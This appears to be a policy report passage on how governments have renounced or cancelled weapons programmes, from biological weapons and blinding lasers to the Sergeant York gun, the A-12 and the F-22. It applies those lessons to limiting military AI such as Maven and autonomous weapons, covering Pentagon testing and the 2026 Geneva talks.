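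The Pentagon could end this hypothetical breach without spending less, by adding users. With about 270,000 users, the same $2 billion would come to less than $7,500 each, which is within 50 per cent of the original figure. More users lower the software's cost per person but make it harder to replace, so a trigger based on unit cost would become less likely to apply as the risk of lock-in grew.

McNicol's method would have trouble with Maven too. His database starts at Milestone B, but Maven was already in wide use when officials proposed to make it a programme of record. It could also never count as cancelled, because troops have already used it. If the Pentagon withdrew it, he could record at most a programme that bought less than planned. Feinberg did not say in his August memo on Palantir which budgets the money would come from, so it may come from several. An office could then cancel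 its own budget line and still have the software through another.

The order to remove Claude would not appear in either set of figures, because no programme ended and no unit cost changed. Offices may have let many smaller AI trials lapse when the money ran out, which would make military AI easier to stop than the 19 per cent suggests. Military AI could equally be harder to stop, because software that reaches users within months skips most of the years in which officials cancelled the 58 programmes.

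## Limits set before a weapon is widely fielded

Governments have sometimes given up a whole category of weapon before their forces came to depend on it. How hard this was depended on who had the power to decide, how many people had a stake in the weapon, what commanders expected to lose, and whether anyone had another use for the staff and buildings.

### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the US Army's Chemical Corps could make biological weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site in Utah, and a factory in Arkansas that loaded disease agents into bombs and spray tanks.

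In the spring of 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of biological and chemical weapons. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, took the idea to President Nixon, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nobody had reviewed the subject as a whole for more than 15 years. The National Security Council staff concluded that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on either kind of weapon. Although the Army had a factory for biological weapons, it therefore had no settled account of when it would use them, so few officers had built plans around them.

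On 25 November 1969, about seven months after Laird's request, Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. The Pentagon was divided over the change, but the president made the decision.

Nixon gave up biological weapons even though secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article suggests two motives. American planners feared that poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap answer to the US nuclear arsenal, and renouncing them was a way to imply that they were not worth having. Nixon was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. His memoirs and Kissinger's do not help explain the decision, since neither mentions it, according to the National Security Archive.

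The same review led to a different decision on chemical weapons. Nixon promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones. He kept the stockpile to deter other countries from using theirs, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*. The United States finished destroying it in July 2023. Nixon decided both questions on the same day, so his temperament cannot explain the difference. The armed forces thought nothing else could do the job of chemical weapons as well, whereas nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack.

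The government converted the biological weapons sites to other research. Nixon ordered Fort Detrick to become a cancer research centre, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), and the Army kept a medical laboratory there for defensive research. The factory in Arkansas became a federal centre for studying toxic substances. Civilian scientists could use buildings and staff equipped to handle dangerous microbes, which must have made the loss of the weapons work easier to accept in Maryland and Arkansas.

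The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that followed Nixon's decision, and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The treaty had no inspection system. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The American renunciation survived because it had never depended on Soviet compliance, but it failed to stop the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most, from building biological weapons.

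### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that it described mainly as a way to find and disable enemy sights and sensors. The Army also said the laser could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) objected that no new threat justified the hurry, and noted that the Army admitted it had not yet settled tactics and doctrine for the weapon.

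The Army approved a contract to produce 50 laser prototypes on 31 August. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry reversed long-standing policy by declaring blinding unacceptable as a method of warfare, according to Human Rights Watch. The Pentagon cancelled the laser on 12 October, six weeks after the Army approved the contract. On 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can add rules for particular weapons.

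Few people had much to lose from the ban. The contractor, Lockheed Martin's Sanders division in New Hampshire, lost the programme. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* valued it at $250 million, though Human Rights Watch had put the planned purchase at $80 million. No unit had trained with the production model, so there was nothing to retire or convert. Armed forces also kept the lasers they valued most, because the protocol does not cover rangefinders, target designators or lasers aimed at optical equipment. Humanitarian groups complained that this left people looking through binoculars or gunsights unprotected.

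The International Committee of the Red Cross paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) presents the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that early rules work. No army has since made these lasers a regular weapon. But it is hard to give the protocol all the credit, because it has no provision for verification and does not forbid countries to develop or stockpile blinding lasers, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Before the ban, eight countries had reportedly worked on tactical lasers, some for twenty years, but none was thought to have put them into full production, so demand was probably modest. The ban may have mattered most because it was in place before an army found a good use for blinding lasers.

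### Missile defence

The American missile defence system called Safeguard used radars and nuclear-armed interceptors to protect Minuteman missile silos. It had far more backers than the laser, including the Army, several big contractors and the communities near the planned bases. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites, one near its capital and one near a missile field. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site with 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union kept its existing defences around Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota and abandoned a half-built one in Montana.

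Once the number of interceptors was fixed, an attacker could cheaply overwhelm them with missiles carrying several warheads. Thirty-four missiles with three warheads each would have used up all 100 interceptors, even if every one hit its target.

The North Dakota site became fully operational on 1 October 1975, the date the Army had set four years earlier. On the same day, the House Appropriations Committee recommended shutting it down. Both chambers had voted to do so by the end of November, and President Ford signed the bill on 9 February 1976. According to the U.S. Army history, the Army had wanted to run the site at full strength at least until the end of the fiscal year to gain experience. The system was meeting its milestones and worked as designed, but Congress closed it because it no longer served much purpose.

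The Safeguard site had at least a limited defensive role from April 1975 to February 1976, according to the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *The End of Safeguard* (2024), which calls the common claim that Safeguard ran for a single day the greatest myth about the site. The Army removed the missiles but adapted one of the two radars for early warning, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977). The Space Force still operates that radar. The concrete pyramid that housed the other radar still stands at Nekoma because nobody found a use for it, and perhaps because its walls are three feet thick.

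The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. It restricted deployment but allowed laboratory research, which American administrations funded throughout, most heavily under Ronald Reagan in the 1980s. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw, citing the danger of attack by terrorists or by hostile states with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and two years later the United States placed the first interceptors of a new system in silos in Alaska.

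Continued research sustained a group of engineers and officers who believed missile defence could work, much as the prototypes had kept the B-1 bomber programme going after 1977. The treaty's opponents also had a new argument, that a defence unable to stop the Soviet Union might still stop North Korea. The limit had been based on a judgement about the Soviet Union, and it lost support when attention moved to other rivals.

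### A constituency without a weapon

A weapons research project can gain defenders even if it never produces a weapon. In 1946 the US government began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. By the end of 1948 the project employed 444 people, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*. Its supporters included a congressional aviation board, which wanted it to have the highest priority in atomic energy research.

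From 1950 to 1959 one general, Donald Keirn, ran the work on nuclear-powered aircraft for both the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed reactors, so the two bodies could hardly disagree about it. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson cancelled the test aircraft, a converted B-36, but the reactor work continued, according to the U.S. Department of War. Late in 1958 *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union had flown a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was wrong, but it helped raise the budget, according to *The US Air Force's Bid to Develop Nuclear-Powered Aircraft*.

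Engineers in Idaho ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, and the government built a hangar and drew up plans for a runway. The Idaho National Laboratory history cites General Electric publicity material from 1959 and letters by an Idaho senator, Henry Dworshak, the latest dated 8 March 1961. President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme on 28 March 1961. By then it had cost about $1 billion and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power, according to the GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963). The auditors also found that the programme's aims had changed frequently.

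In 1948 an expert panel predicted that a nuclear aircraft would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion. By 1961 the government had spent half that sum and had no aircraft, but the work was not obviously behind the forecast. The reason for wanting the aircraft had weakened by then, because long-range missiles could reach the Soviet Union faster and without a crew near a reactor.

The programme's defenders kept it going for eight years after Wilson cancelled the test aircraft, until Kennedy ended it. No squadron flew the plane and no war plan relied on it. Kennedy had to disappoint contractors, two agencies and a senator, which is much easier than taking away equipment that people use every day.

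### Whether military AI fits the pattern

Military AI has little in common with the cases of successful restraint. Diplomats could define a blinding laser in a sentence, and the armed forces that renounced it gave up only one device. Officers use Maven for targeting, situation reports and logistics, so "military AI" is too broad a category to renounce. A limit has to apply to a particular use, such as launching a nuclear weapon or attacking people without human approval.

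There is also less time to set limits. Maven's number of users doubled between January and September 2026, so a review as long as Nixon's that began in January would have ended with nearly twice as many people to consult and retrain. Autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets by themselves, may also be past the early stage. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against these weapons, states that armed forces are already deploying them in Ukraine.

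Autonomous weapons differ most from these earlier weapons in their military value. Nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary for the United States, and missiles did the same for the nuclear bomber. An army whose drones lose their radio link to jamming has no such substitute for a drone that can finish an attack alone. Some commanders may overrate autonomy, as the Army perhaps overrated its laser, but commanders are more likely to resist a ban on something they have seen work.

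Compliance would be hard to check as well. The ABM treaty was workable partly because satellites could photograph a radar the size of an office block. But two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that determines whether an operator must approve each strike, and an army could change that setting overnight. Compliance with the biological weapons treaty was similarly hard to check, and the Soviet Union exploited this for about twenty years. Inspectors could learn more from a drone's records of how it chose its targets, but governments are unlikely to hand these to a rival, though they might show them to their own auditors.

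These difficulties apply mainly to treaties. A government that wants to limit its own forces can inspect its own software. Nixon's decision on biological weapons was also unilateral, and it held despite Soviet cheating.

### American rules in late 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase it does not clearly define. It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons. Because the directive is department policy, a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

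In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added firmer rules on AI and autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence authorization bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

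The record of target selection is probably the most useful of these requirements, because investigators could use it to trace mistakes and to check whether people ever reject the machine's choices. The rules would do less to relieve time pressure. The Patriot operator who shot down a British aircraft in 2003 could have intervened, but had about a minute to decide.

Two other political factors make restraint harder. The committee wants the Pentagon's independent test office to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The same bill would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, whose responsibilities would include training and doctrine. There are good reasons to have one, since proper training might prevent accidents like those with Patriot, but it would also give these systems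 a constituency, which the blinding laser never had.

Most of the draft follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who aimed to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act was a separate Democratic proposal. The committee's text is vaguer about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills, although surveillance was one of the two issues the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over.

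None of this was law by the autumn. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still urging Congress to include such limits in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). Even if Congress does, the rules concern weapons and the use of force, so they would affect how officers use Maven for targeting but would not make it any easier for the Pentagon to replace the system.

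### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the CCW, the convention that produced the laser protocol. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of possible rules by a group of government experts, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Maven appears to fall outside this definition because people choose its targets. The Red Cross supports banning the least predictable systems and those that target people directly, and restricting where, when and against what states could use the rest.

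The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chairman told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). But in March he had warned that states struggled to agree even on non-binding points, according to ThePrint. In November the convention's 128 member states met to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed to a treaty mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Stop Killer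 Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Both views are reasonable, since the experts have a mandate to write an instrument for the first time, but armed forces will have at least two more years to train with the weapons in the meantime.

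The laser protocol passed under the same consensus rule in 1995 because the United States had changed its position six weeks earlier. The rule therefore allows early limits but gives every major military power a veto.

States that want a ban could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines. Landmines were already a standard weapon when most countries renounced them, so the treaty shows that governments can give up something their armies use. However, the United States and Russia never joined, and several European members have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. The withdrawals suggest that the countries most afraid of attack are the least likely to keep such promises.

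### Turning a platform down

A defence ministry can also avoid dependence without a ban, by evaluating a product and declining it. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine *Republik* reported that the Swiss army's staff had assessed Palantir's software and recommended looking at alternatives. The staff reportedly could not rule out that American authorities would gain access to Swiss data, and worried that the army would need Palantir's specialists to run the system. Palantir disputed the account.

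If the report is accurate, the staff estimated switching costs before the army had incurred any. The army had no users to retrain and no data to move, so it lost little by rejecting the software except the software's benefits. Those benefits may be real, and the army will have to get them from another product or do without.

Switzerland was also well placed to refuse because it is not at war and does not belong to NATO, which bought a version of Maven in 2025. A NATO member that rejected the software would have to find another way to exchange targets and maps with allies who use it, and this becomes harder with each ally that adopts it.

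Refusals like this are hard to count. Armies announce contracts but seldom announce that they tested a product and rejected it, so the known cases depend on journalists obtaining internal documents. Military AI may meet more resistance at this stage than is publicly known.

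## Ending a programme already under way

A force can decline a system before buying it, as the Swiss army's staff reportedly advised with Palantir's software, but not once the system is in production or in service. Governments have stopped programmes even at that stage, after spending billions of dollars and sometimes against the wishes of the service that ordered the weapon.

### The Sergeant York gun

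In the late 1970s the US Army wanted an armoured anti-aircraft gun to protect its forward troops from Soviet helicopters. It planned to buy 614 of them, called the Sergeant York, for about $4 billion. It wanted them within six and a half years, although comparable Army weapons had taken 12 years on average, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). The Army hoped to save time mainly by testing less before production.

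Ford Aerospace won the production contract in May 1981. The Army could buy guns at fixed prices in each of three years, but it had to decide by set dates, regardless of how the gun was performing. The fixed prices helped keep costs stable, which is unusual for a new weapon, but they also pressured officials to buy on schedule or lose the price. The Army had ordered 146 guns before anyone tested the weapon in realistic battlefield conditions.

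In September 1983 Congress created an independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reports to the defence secretary and Congress instead of to the services. The Pentagon cannot approve full production of a major weapon until the director has reported on whether its tests were adequate and whether it is fit for combat. The Army had decided to produce the Sergeant York gun before the law passed, but the new office monitored the decisive trials, which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had ordered at a cost of $54 million. He held back further production until he saw the results. Congress let the programme continue on condition that he certify the gun met its contract specifications, according to Time.

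The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications that testers checked. Army evaluators concluded from the battlefield trials that it did significantly better than the weapon it was meant to replace, but the independent office judged it a marginal improvement that could not do its job and was too often out of action. Weinberger agreed with the office and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, when the Army had 64 guns and the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion. He expected to save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). DIVAD, short for division air defence, was another name for the gun.

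Stopping a weapon at this stage was rare. When Weinberger suspended production in 1984, Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) called it the first such shutdown since the Army's Cheyenne helicopter 15 years earlier. The budget mattered as well as the test results. The Christian Science Monitor editorial *Scrapping the York gun* pointed out that Weinberger expected no real increase in spending the next year and had to cut something.

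The Los Angeles Times (1986) raised a sharper objection, that the government could have completed a large number of guns for about what it cost to cancel them. That is a reason to fault Weinberger only if the guns were worth having, and a stronger reason to fault the decision to order 146 of them before the trials. Cancelling did hurt the Army, which still lacked a good defence against Soviet helicopters. Some reformers urged it to consider simpler existing missiles, but it began another ambitious programme, as Time's *Son of the Sergeant York* reported.

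### The A-12 attack plane

In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years late and spending $120 million to $150 million a month, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. They told the government they could not finish at the agreed price and offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if it paid their costs from then on.

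Unlike most programmes, which continue unless somebody stops them, the A-12 needed government help to continue, because the companies could not afford to fulfil the contract they had signed. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney declined to recommend that President Bush grant them relief, and the Navy terminated the contract on 7 January 1991.

Cheney also had reason to distrust the people defending the plane. *The A-12, Settled At Last* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014) reports that the Navy's managers and the companies had each kept two sets of books, an honest one and a false one to show the other side. The Navy told Cheney that the plane was on time and on budget, and he repeated this to Congress. When the press began reporting otherwise in 1990, he ordered an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general, and he cancelled the plane after reading the findings. FAS's *A-12 Avenger II* cites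 an estimate that the plane would have taken up to 70 per cent of the Navy's aircraft budget within three years.

The government had paid $2.68 billion by then. The $5 billion often quoted as the plane's cost is close to the full contract price. The programme had produced only half of a full-size model, so no squadron had to give anything up. The Navy enlarged its existing F/A-18 fighter into the Super Hornet instead.

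Getting out of the contract took another 23 years. The Navy demanded the return of about $1.35 billion, and the companies sued, arguing that the government had withheld what it had learned about stealth from earlier aircraft. The companies owed the money if they had broken the contract, but the government owed them their costs if it had ended the contract for its own convenience. In 1996 a court awarded the companies $1.2 billion, but an appeals court reversed the award. The companies' argument depended on military secrets that no court could safely examine, so in 2011 the Supreme Court left each side with the money it already had. In 2014, after five trials and three appeals, the companies settled by giving the Navy aircraft and services worth $400 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*.

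The government came out slightly ahead, but for most of that time it risked losing more than a billion dollars. Cheney had left the Pentagon in January 1993, so his successors bore that risk. An office that lets a software licence lapse faces much less risk of this kind, because there is no half-finished work to argue over.

### The F-22 fighter

The Air Force originally wanted 750 F-22s. Successive reviews cut the number to 183, at a total cost of $64.5 billion, of which Congress had provided more than $62 billion by 2009. Lockheed Martin estimated that the plane directly supported 25,000 jobs, and the programme had roughly 1,040 suppliers, according to Gertler's (2009) Congressional Research Service report, *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program*.

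President George W. Bush's administration tried to stop at 183 F-22s and asked for no money to prepare for more. Congress added $523 million towards another 20 anyway, but barred the Pentagon from spending more than $140 million of it until the next president certified whether buying more planes or closing the production line was in the national interest. The Pentagon released enough money to prepare for four more planes.

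President Obama kept Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, who proposed stopping at 187. The Air Force chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, still said in public that "243 is the military requirement", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Military Requirement Is 243*. But he accepted the decision, and Air Force leaders signed letters supporting it. The Senate Armed Services Committee nevertheless added $1.75 billion for seven more planes, by what its chairman, Carl Levin, called "a very close vote", according to the Congressional Record.

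Obama told legislators he would veto any bill that paid for more F-22s, and Gates and the White House chief of staff telephoned senators. Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, where Lockheed assembled the plane, said he had never seen the White House lobby so hard. On 21 July 2009 the Senate removed the money by 58 votes to 40, according to Government Executive's *Senate rejects F-22 funding* (2009). John McCain, who sponsored the amendment with Levin, had been unsure of the result a few hours earlier and credited Obama and Gates with the size of the win. The final defence bills paid for no more F-22s and took back $383 million of the advance money.

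Gates said that faster production of the F-35, which Lockheed also builds, would make up for the jobs lost on the F-22 (Baker 2009). This was only partly true, because the Air Force had estimated that only about 11 per cent of the F-22's main suppliers also worked on the F-35. The promise of F-35 work mattered most to Lockheed, which had the most influence and could expect to earn more from the F-35 than it lost on the F-22.

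### Closing bases as a package

Military bases are even harder to close than production lines, because each is a large employer in a known place. In 1977 Congress passed a law that made closures slow and easy to challenge, and for about a decade the Pentagon closed no major base.

In 1988 Congress let an independent commission draw up a list of military bases to close, and in 1990 it set a standard procedure. The defence secretary proposes closures, and the commission holds hearings and can change the list. The president must then accept or reject the whole list. If he accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution rejecting the entire list within 45 days. Congress blocked none of the lists drawn up in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, and the five rounds together closed more than 100 major bases.

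Suppose a list names 30 bases in 30 congressional districts. If the House votes on them one at a time, each threatened member can promise to protect colleagues' bases in return for help, and all 30 bases may survive. If it votes on the list as a whole, only 30 of the 435 members lose a base. Those 30 can still tell voters that they fought the closure and that a commission overruled them. The president can also veto a resolution rejecting the list, so opponents of the closures may need two-thirds of both chambers to block them. Opponents of the F-22, by contrast, needed a majority to stop the programme.

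The base-closure method depends on legislators agreeing to bind themselves before they know whose bases are on the list. The 2005 round cost about $35 billion, against the $21 billion that planners expected, and Congress refused the Pentagon's later requests for another. Congress has never used the method for weapons programmes. That would be harder, because a fighter and a submarine do different jobs, whereas two training bases may be interchangeable. The method might work better for overlapping software tools, provided that someone outside the offices that bought them compiled the list.

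### Israel's Lavi fighter

In 1980 Israel's government approved the Lavi, a fighter that Israel Aircraft Industries would design and build. American military aid paid for most of it, and the first prototype flew on the last day of 1986. By then officials in Washington estimated that each plane would cost far more than Israel expected. Dov Zakheim, the Pentagon official who led their study, set out alternatives that included buying more American F-16s. Israel had also cut public spending sharply in 1985 to end inflation of several hundred per cent a year, and senior officers wanted to spend the Lavi's money on other equipment.

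On 30 August 1987 the Israeli cabinet voted 12 to 11, with one abstention, to cancel the Lavi fighter. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir wanted to keep it, and it would have survived by one vote if Moshe Nissim, the finance minister and a member of Shamir's own party, had sided with him. Israel bought F-16s instead. Thousands of aircraft workers lost their jobs, and another minister, Moshe Arens, resigned in protest.

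The Pentagon had a stake in the decision, since it was recommending an American plane over a possible export rival. But it was also paying for the Lavi, so it had a reason to estimate the cost accurately, and Israel's finance ministry shared its doubts. Israel Aircraft Industries later finished a third prototype to test its electronics. Unlike the four B-1 bombers that the Pentagon kept flying after 1977, this prototype did not revive its programme.

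### Was it luck?

Several conditions recur in these cases, although none of the cases has all of them in a strong form.

| Case | Evidence from outside the programme | Substitute | Who took the political risk | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant York, 1985 | Independent test report | None ready | Weinberger | Flat budget expected |
| A-12, 1991 | Inspector general's investigation | Super Hornet, later | Cheney | Plane threatened the Navy's other aircraft |
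| F-22, 2009 | Little that was new | F-35 | Obama and Gates | Two wars and a large deficit |
| Bases, 1988–2005 | Commission's list | Remaining bases | Spread across the commission, president and Congress | Mostly shrinking forces |
| Lavi, 1987 | American cost study | F-16 | A bare cabinet majority | Austerity after very high inflation |

Money was short in nearly every case. That fits McNicol's finding that cancellations cluster when equipment budgets fall, and it supports the objection that success is partly luck, since officials cannot arrange a recession, the end of the Cold War or a finance minister who breaks with his party. These are also cases in which the government succeeded. Cheney failed to end the V-22 even though he had a tight budget, could offer cheaper helicopters and was willing to take the blame.

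The Marines' resistance probably explains much of the difference. The Air Force's leaders backed the decision to end F-22 production, many Israeli officers wanted the Lavi's money spent elsewhere, and the Navy's managers had discredited themselves over the A-12. Of the services in the table, only the Army was still making a serious case for its weapon when it was cancelled, and Weinberger had an independent report to counter that case.

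The F-22 allows a rough comparison of the effects of timing and political effort. Under Bush, Congress added money for the plane against the administration's wishes. Within a year, the same defence secretary made much the same case, and the Senate took money out. By then the financial crisis had deepened, and voters had elected a new Congress and a new president. But the biggest visible change was that the new president threatened a veto and had his staff telephone senators, which he could not have done for every programme.

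Officials also need evidence in hand to take advantage of luck. Weinberger could use the Sergeant York trials in 1985 because Congress had created the test office two years earlier. Cheney already had the inspector general's findings when the companies ran out of money. For military AI, where spending is growing fast, evidence is the condition officials can do most about now.

### Who tests military AI

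There is little public information about how the Pentagon tests AI once soldiers are using it, and the offices that would do this testing are small. The office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of AI buying across the federal government, recommended that agencies start collecting lessons from past purchases and applying them to new ones.

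In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the independent test office whose report ended the Sergeant York from about 94 staff to 46 and ended most of its contractor support. The authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. The office's cyber team, probably the one closest to software like Maven, fell from ten posts to five and then rose to nine. Lawmakers citing the same audit count a bigger fall in civilian posts, from 126 to 30.

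Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant or not required by law, and that cutting it would save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops sooner. Some people with no stake in his policy support the case. A former senior defence official told Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that equipment was unlikely to become less safe, because the services run the tests themselves and write the first evaluations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, said the office had taken on too much over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". He also said Congress saw the office as an honest broker.

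The Sergeant York case counters the argument that the services already test their own weapons. The Army had tested the gun and found it good, but Weinberger needed a second opinion on the same trials from people whose careers did not depend on it. He expected cancelling the gun to save $3 billion in 1985 dollars, equal to ten years of the savings Hegseth hoped for. The testing office should not be credited with a cancellation like this every decade, though, and most of its reports did not end a programme. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, thought that the office had its main effect before it reported, because the services test more carefully when they know it will tell Congress about any shortcuts.

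The auditors found that the remaining staff each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know. For about two months they also lost access to test data held by a contractor. The list of programmes the office oversees fell by a third in one year, from 265 to 173. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). So the cut does not explain the whole drop, but 173 is far below the earlier range of 237 to 266.

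The gap is widest in fast-track purchasing, which is often used for AI. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route. Its staff told the auditors that the services could use the route to avoid realistic trials.

### The dispute over faster buying

Congress debated for much of 2025 how far to loosen the rules. The Senate's draft of the annual defence act proposed an alternative testing route for new technology, with fewer fixed requirements at the start and more testing by the companies. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, objected that this would blur the line between operational tests and developmental tests, which look for design faults early. A company can do much of its own developmental testing, but it has an obvious interest in the result of an operational test.

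Supporters wanted to speed up buying and bring in new firms, and they had a point about testing. The Government Accountability Office had also criticized the Pentagon's test policies for failing to involve testers early and repeatedly, which matters most for software that changes every few weeks. It made 13 recommendations in December 2025. In August 2026, members of both armed services committees complained in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that the Pentagon had acted on none of them. The Pentagon had so far mainly cut testing rather than made it faster.

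Four years after giving Microsoft the project to build an augmented-reality headset, the Army's managers had still not decided how many soldiers would have to find it acceptable. An inspector general warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on something troops might not want to use, and most soldiers in a trial reported at least one physical ailment. The Army had spent $1.5 billion by the time Anduril took over. The trials helped to end Microsoft's role, but without an agreed pass mark they could not show whether the idea itself had failed.

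The draft acts also proposed requiring suppliers to certify their costs only on contracts above $10 million, up from $2 million. Neither threshold would apply to Maven, because the Army bought its licences as a "commercial" product, which is exempt. The price of Palantir's licences may be fair, but officials have less information with which to check. Opponents of the F-22 could quote an official cost of $351 million per aircraft, while anyone arguing that Maven was poor value would struggle to find an equivalent figure.

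### What the next Congress can do

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and several of the members who wrote to Hegseth about the test office will be in the majority. They would be working against the executive, though, which makes ending a programme harder. Of the 58 cancellations McNicol counted, Congress started only ten. Obama's veto threat helped to end the F-22, whereas President Trump could use his veto to protect a programme he favours.

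Lawmakers' strongest power is over money, because the Pentagon cannot spend what Congress does not provide. If Congress funds the government through stopgap laws, the budget line that pays for Maven would normally stay at about $240 million a year instead of rising to the more than $2 billion requested. Stopgap laws hold back good and bad spending alike, though, and Congress can grant exceptions. They also would not affect any money that reaches Palantir through other budgets, which Feinberg's August memo may allow.

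Congress can also provide money and hold part of it back until a condition is met, as it did with the Sergeant York and the F-22. The York's condition was based on contract specifications, and the gun met 86 per cent of them while failing at its job. A condition on Maven would do more good if it required an operational test. Congress could immediately release part of the $1.5 billion meant for wider access, and release the rest after the test office had compared Maven with a rival product on the same task, with equal training for both groups of users. Nobody has published such a comparison, and if Maven won, its supporters would have much stronger evidence than growth in user numbers.

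A cap on total spending is another option. From 1998 Congress limited what the Air Force could spend on producing F-22s, and by 2009 the programme was a little over $3 billion below the limit. At the average price so far, that was enough for about 16 more planes, too few to reach the 243 the Air Force wanted. A software programme can satisfy the cost-per-unit rule by adding users, but it couldn't meet a spending cap that way, though a cap might push the Pentagon to move the spending elsewhere.

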